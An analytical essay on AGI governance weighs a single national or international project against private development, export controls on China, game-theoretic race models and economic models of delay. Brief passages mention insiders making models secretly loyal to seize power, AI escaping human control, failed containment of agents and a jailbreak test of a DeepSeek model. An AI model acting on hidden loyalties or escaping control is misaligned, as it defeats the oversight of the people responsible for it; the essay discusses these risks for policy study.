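Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network, is a more useful precedent for sharing control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. The founders moved quickly by signing temporary agreements and promising to renegotiate them. The network covered the globe by 1969. The permanent agreements took effect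 in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent.

The United States accepted these limits even though it had the technology to build a network alone. But satellites mattered much less to military power than AGI would, and the U.S. government had developed much of the technology itself. Intelsat's members also wanted to build quickly, partly because the United States wanted a victory in the space race. Their success is evidence that countries can share a valuable technology, but not that they would agree to restrict its development.

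### Whether the West should have one project

A single project would give one group control of the most capable AI systems. For this reason, Forethought concluded in a 2024 note, with great uncertainty, that merging all Western AGI development is "probably net bad". Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind it. In the worst case, a few people could make its models secretly loyal to them and use those models to seize permanent power.

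A government could spread some of that power by limiting the project to pretraining and safety testing, and by making it share models close to the frontier with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a monopoly's leaders could stop sharing the models once they were powerful enough, while companies in a competitive market have to sell their products to survive.

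Power is already concentrated, however. Belfield estimates that a merger might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. That is a smaller change than replacing an open market, but customers and employees would still have no other developer to turn to.

Forethought's note is also unsure how much a merger would reduce racing, since regulation could restrain several companies and competition sometimes encourages safer practice. One project would be easier to guard against theft but would attract more determined thieves. The case for a single project depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 75 percent, as in Gan's main example, could accept the rest of the note's reasoning and still prefer one project.

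Forethought's 2026 proposal is more favorable to an international project because it involves several democracies that could restrain one another. It tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible option, but says that well-regulated private development might carry less risk of concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that any such arrangement should be temporary, with permanent terms to follow.

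The 2024 note also suggests a milder alternative, in which private companies would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. That body could order a pause without owning the models, so the people who controlled it would have less power to abuse.

### Mistakes, staff and the transition

Critics also object that one project would be a single point of failure. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 34 percent, so a single project would have to be more than three times as dangerous as each developer to match that risk. But the benefit of merging them shrinks as their failures become more correlated, and because they use similar methods, they could all miss the same danger.

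Research is different, because if several teams try different ways of controlling AI, only one needs to succeed. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead of one site. This would preserve some variety, but the laboratories' shared management could still cut funding for the approach that would have worked.

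Strict security could drive away staff. Belfield describes government facilities with cramped, windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, and intrusive checks on employees' finances and private lives. Rules that excluded foreign citizens would shut out many current AI researchers. Private developers may need similar security to stop state hackers, but Belfield expects them to adopt it only if the government requires it of their competitors too.

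Researchers would also be unable to leave for a more careful employer. Amodei credits competition for recruits with spreading good safety practices, and that pressure would disappear if only one organization did frontier work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends stronger whistleblower protections. These would matter much more if resigning meant leaving the field.

The transition itself would be dangerous, because companies that expected to lose the right to train frontier models in a year would have reason to train as many as possible before then. A temporary freeze on large training runs could prevent this rush, but a government able to enforce one might not need a single project to slow development. Belfield also expects a public project to start late, because chipmakers would already have promised their current products to other buyers and the project would have to order the next generation.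 Someone would also have to take over or cancel the companies' infrastructure contracts, including Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments.

### Keeping ownership private and widespread

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or public ownership. That history is a reason for skepticism, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

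Bostrom (2025) takes the danger seriously and proposes an alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. People, investment funds and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more private AGI companies. The host government would regulate the companies' safety but promise not to nationalize them or impose punitive taxes. The companies could make that promise more credible by placing data centers in several countries. Those countries could also hold digital keys, and a large enough group of the countries could use them to shut down the machines if the host government broke its promise.

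Bostrom argues that established property law may be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI, and that private investors could supply money that governments might struggle to find. A company could also start sooner than a treaty organization.

Bostrom also disputes that public ownership would be fairer. A U.S. government project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Such a project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is modest, and it reflects the division of money better than the division of control. American voters could remove the government that ran their project, but small shareholders often can't remove a company's leaders.

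Anthropic's public offering now lets outside investors share in the company's profits, but the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general votes and a trust elects most of the board. Bostrom would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely. Wider voting rights would give outsiders more say, but would also leave Anthropic's leaders less protected from shareholders who object to a costly delay.

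Widespread ownership does not end the race either. Bostrom acknowledges that when one company refuses to sell a harmful product, a competitor may sell it instead, and he takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. Ending the domestic race requires a single developer, but a public body need not own it. If several companies were too dangerous, the government could license only one and keep its shares open to investors everywhere.

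A licensed private monopoly would still have too little financial reason to protect outsiders. It could also be hard to restrain. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will resist any attempt to confiscate the company, but those leaders would also lose money if a regulator ordered a long pause.

Under Bostrom's plan, the government would keep the power to halt dangerous development. But Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly, and suggests officials might have to work inside the company or form a partnership with it. The result could look much like Belfield's public-private partnership, with ownership open to a wider group of investors.

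## Whether the gain in safety survives foreign rivals and outweighs delay

A law that slowed every American company would leave developers in other countries free to continue. Advocates of restriction therefore have to show that foreign rivals would not undo most of the gain in safety, and that the remaining gain would outweigh the benefits people lose by waiting for better AI.

### China's distance from the frontier

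China is the main concern. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled developers pursuing the frontier. Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. In early December the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months behind the best public closed models.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's output of processing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and they cannot make enough of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI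 data centers had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Still, Chinese chips are becoming more useful. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But running a finished model is less demanding than training a new frontier model.

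Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly by working around U.S. export controls. According to Anthropic, they smuggle chips and train their models on the answers of American models. They also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which the controls allow because they cover chip sales but not remote access. In one smuggling case, U.S. prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasize these workarounds, since tighter controls would hold back its competitors, but Epoch AI's estimate also points to a large gap in computing power.

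### How soon rivals would catch up

If American companies stopped work at the frontier while Chinese developers, six months behind, kept up their current pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in six months. But some of that pace comes from copying, and they could not copy models that no one had built. If they advanced only half as fast on their own, catching up would take a year.

The gap in computing power suggests that catching up could take longer. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the level at which the leader had paused in a little over two years, and one with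 a hundredth in about four and a half. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) later put the improvement at about sixfold a year, which would cut the first of these times to about 15 months.

Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, or it could speed up if AI does research. On these figures, if only the United States restricted development, Chinese developers might take anywhere from several months to a few years to pass the point where American developers had stopped.

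A company could also try to escape an American law by moving abroad, but it would still need advanced chips. Carlsmith points out that their production depends on a few firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. The United States and its allies could refuse to supply a company that moved. Relocation is therefore a smaller problem than competition from developers already abroad.

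### Would restriction hand China the lead?

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government puts them to use faster, sells cheap AI services across much of the world, and becomes better able to hack foreign infrastructure and monitor its own population.

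Opponents of restriction can argue that slowing American companies would bring the second version closer and that the new leaders might be less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a U.S. government test using a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

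But the two versions differ in whether Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. Neither version depends on limiting American companies. Anthropic also warns that a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its paper is therefore a stronger argument for restricting China's chip supply than for leaving American developers alone.

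Export controls and a domestic pause could work together. A six-month pause would leave the United States a year ahead if it started with an 18-month lead, but two months behind if it started with a four-month lead. Export controls that lengthened the lead would give American companies more time to work on safety, which fits Amodei's condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead. But the controls could also make China less willing to join an agreement later, since it would be bargaining with a country that was trying to hold it back.

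In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, questions whether a lead is worth protecting if that means sacrificing safety. Abiri cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules to extend it gains little. Opponents of restrictions can cite the same figures, because a country with a short lead cannot slow down for long without losing it.

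Abiri also disputes that regulation slows innovation, citing companies that say clear rules streamlined their work. That is a good reply to people who oppose audits or disclosure for fear of China, but it helps advocates of a speed limit less, because a speed limit is meant to slow development.

### RAND's model of a race between countries

Losing control of AI would endanger China too, which could give its government a reason to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when that reason would be strong enough. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline speed or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. One of them is certain to build AGI and gains A, while the other gains a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose c because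 of the added danger.

Two countries at the same speed have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For illustration, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 30 percent. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | Rival stays at the baseline | Rival accelerates |
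|---|---|---|
| **Country stays at the baseline** | 70 | 58 − c |
| **Country accelerates** | 82 − c | 70 − c |

The gain from accelerating alone is 12. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 15, a country that expects its rival to stay at the baseline gets 70 by staying there too and 67 by accelerating. This is a coordination game, and as with the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, either speed can last if both countries choose it.

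In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. It faces the danger either way, so holding back leaves it 12 worse off and protects nobody. This is the strongest theoretical support for the view that a country should not restrict its developers unilaterally.

The result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two created more. If one accelerating country lowered each side's payoff by 15 and two lowered it by 30, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 43 by holding back and 40 by accelerating too, so it would do better to hold back even without an agreement. American companies currently do much of the world's frontier work, so slowing them would probably remove some danger even if China continued.

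In a further version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because each country still has many rounds of ordinary benefits to lose if cooperation breaks down. Governments that wait until AGI looks close may therefore find an agreement harder to reach.

Carlsmith gives a similar example. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes ahead alone, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither does. If the rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush ahead of it. If it is not, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and few advantages would be worth that. He warns that a government can cause the race it fears by assuming its rival will race.

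Both examples require the two governments to see roughly the same danger. A government that considers the risk negligible will accelerate development regardless of what its rival does, and would not want an agreement. Evidence that persuades both governments of the danger could therefore promote restraint as much as a treaty clause.

They would also need a way to catch cheating. Large data centers are hard to hide, but a small team could work on better methods undetected. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, which continued in secret for years despite a treaty. Deciding when to allow new models would also be difficult, because international inspectors would need access to technical secrets, and each country would expect them to leak those secrets to the other. Carlsmith concludes that monitoring computing power could support a joint pause of at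 least a few years, but he doubts that one could last for decades.

### What people lose by waiting

Even a restriction that every country obeyed would delay new medicines and higher incomes. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper published in a journal the following year, asks how much risk of extinction those benefits would justify. In the simplest version, each year of advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a person's annual consumption, is v. Society should keep using AI until

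v = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 times a year's consumption. If AI produces growth of 10 percent a year, the highest annual risk worth taking at present is 10 percent divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent. People should therefore continue with AI for now if the risk is 1 percent a year, but stop immediately if it is 2 percent.

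How long people should keep using AI depends on how fast extra income loses its value to those who are already well off, which Jones measures with a parameter γ. When γ is 1 and the risk is 1 percent a year, people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a total risk of 33 percent for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent and a 57 percent rise in consumption.

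Jones also treats AI as a single gamble that people either take or refuse. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| | 10% annual growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ close to 1** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk from AI, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, so the case for accepting a serious risk from AI depends far more on medical advances than on economic growth.

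Restrictions usually affect when AI is developed, whereas Jones mainly asks whether to use it at all. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research is still reducing the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. The original results contained a coding error, and with the corrected code, a pause is the best choice under some of the assumptions.

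*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. Such a society does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. In each part of the economy, the technology is worth using only if the damage it could do there is below a threshold. That threshold rises as people become more confident that the technology is safe. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that the threshold falls if older technology is improving quickly, because society then gives up less by waiting.

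They also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to productivity, faster improvement also increases the danger more quickly, and mistakes made before people understand the technology do more harm. This counts against the common argument that AI is too promising to delay.

People often discover a technology's faults by using it, so introducing it slowly can delay those discoveries. This is a reason to use AI early where mistakes are small and reversible, such as in office software, but not where a mistake could be permanent.

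### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching it when

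(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people would accept those odds, and Bostrom does not recommend them. The calculation treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. It also compares launching now with never launching, when people could instead wait for the risk to fall. His next model includes that choice. If p is the current risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, the best time to wait is

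t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative result, there is no reason to wait. The table shows its results for Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400.

| Current risk | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| **20%** | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
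| **50%** | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting mostly means that more people die of other causes, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after a company has built a superintelligent system, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing for months or a few years before using the system widely. Competition would make this pause difficult, because the developer would be holding back the most valuable product in the world while its rivals caught up. The plan therefore depends more than most on a rule that applies to every developer. It also assumes that the developer could contain the system during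 the pause, and OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in 2026.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting. A death rate of 1 in 40 is 2.5 percent a year, but about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. The lower figure is more suitable for a delay of a few years, because most people now alive will not die until much later.

Counting future generations changes the answer more. A delay of a few years matters little to them, because they can still enjoy safe superintelligence when it arrives, whereas they would never exist if humanity died out first. For them, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization in the meantime. Carlsmith estimates that risk at roughly 0.1 percent a year. On his figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI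 by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

In Jones's model, caring about the future can favor taking risks. AI that halves the death rate can justify an extinction risk of about 90 percent, because the alternative in the model is to go without AI forever, which would deny longer lives to every later generation. This argument is much weaker if people can wait and still get the technology.

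Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers for humanity as a whole and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Company leaders who value their own lives highly could therefore still move too fast from the perspective of future generations.

### Do companies move faster than society should want?

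Some opponents of restriction doubt that companies move too fast. Economists who study innovation have usually worried that companies move too slowly, because a company keeps only part of the value of what it invents. If a new model is worth $100 billion to the public and its developer earns $5 billion, the developer has too little reason to hurry. Competition could then push development closer to the pace that is best for society.

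This is a good argument for most products, but it leaves out how much of the harm the company would bear. A developer that earns far less than its product is worth can still take far too much risk if its share of the harm is smaller still. On Jones's figures, society should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7 percent. A company that received 5 percent of the benefits and bore 5 percent of the losses would choose the same limit. If it bore only 1 percent of the losses, it would accept five times as much risk, or about 8.3 percent a year.

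Shareholders of a frontier developer probably bear a far smaller share of the losses from a catastrophe than of the company's profits, since they can lose only what they invested. Rivalry makes the difference larger. If an early release brings in $1 billion, $800 million of which would otherwise have gone to a competitor, the company counts the full $1 billion as a gain, although most of it is a transfer between firms.

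The argument still limits what a restriction should cover. Where the possible harm is small or falls mostly on customers, as with a tool that helps doctors read scans, companies may well be developing AI too slowly, and delay would seriously harm patients.

### A break-even example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that a catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the future, and that the delay reduces that value by 2 percent. If foreign rivals undo half of the improvement in safety, 2.5 points remain, which is enough to outweigh the delay. If they undo three-quarters, only 1.25 points remain, and the loss from delay is larger. The rule breaks even when they undo 60 percent.

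How bad a delay would be depends heavily on who is right in the dispute between Bostrom and Carlsmith. The next table shows the results if the rule still brings the 5-point improvement but delays advanced AI by two years.

| Whose interests count, and the yearly cost of delay | Cost of two years | Share that rivals could undo before the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| **All future generations (0.1%)** | 0.2% | 96% |
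| **People now alive, Carlsmith's death rate (0.75%)** | 1.5% | 70% |
| **People now alive, Bostrom's death rate (2.5%)** | 5% | Almost none |

Someone who gives great weight to future generations can therefore support a national restriction even if other countries undo most of its effect. For someone who counts only people now alive and accepts Bostrom's death rate, the gain in safety would roughly equal the harm from delay if every country obeyed the restriction. If rivals undid any significant part of its effect, the harm would be greater than the gain.

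The table leaves out who ends up in control. In the first case, the rule's benefit of 2.5 exceeded its cost of 2. If the rule also raised by 1 percentage point the chance that an authoritarian government gains lasting dominance, and such a future were worth half as much as a free one, the cost would rise by 0.5 and the rule would only break even. Someone who thought permanent dictatorship almost as bad as extinction would then reject the rule.

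Foreign rivals can also more than cancel the gain in safety. In Carlsmith's example, the risk was 50 percent if your own country rushed ahead and 60 percent if its rival did. A restriction that only let the rival get there first would therefore raise the risk by 10 percentage points.

### When restraint does net harm

Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks its advocates should be more open about how it could backfire. His greatest worry is that enforcing it worldwide would concentrate power. He also fears that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, either by regulating their own companies when those states do not, or by agreeing to an international pause that gives those states time to catch up.

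A badly designed pause could do harm even if there were no foreign rivals. Bostrom warns that a pause imposed too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military, with less public oversight. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the officials in charge would always have a reason to wait a little longer.

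Because of that last danger, the conditions for lifting a restriction matter as much as the conditions for imposing it. Some advocates would keep a ban until scientists could prove that superintelligence was safe. Carlsmith considers this too strict, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. Suppose researchers have reduced the risk from AI to 1 percent, and another year of work would lower it by 0.05 percentage points. If other catastrophes that safe AI could prevent pose a 0.1 percent risk to civilization each year, the extra year adds more risk than it removes.

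He would instead review the restriction at each new level of capability, and loosen it when waiting no longer improved safety enough or when developers outside the agreement were about to catch up. A regulator could apply this rule only if it knew roughly how fast the risk was falling, which nobody can yet measure.
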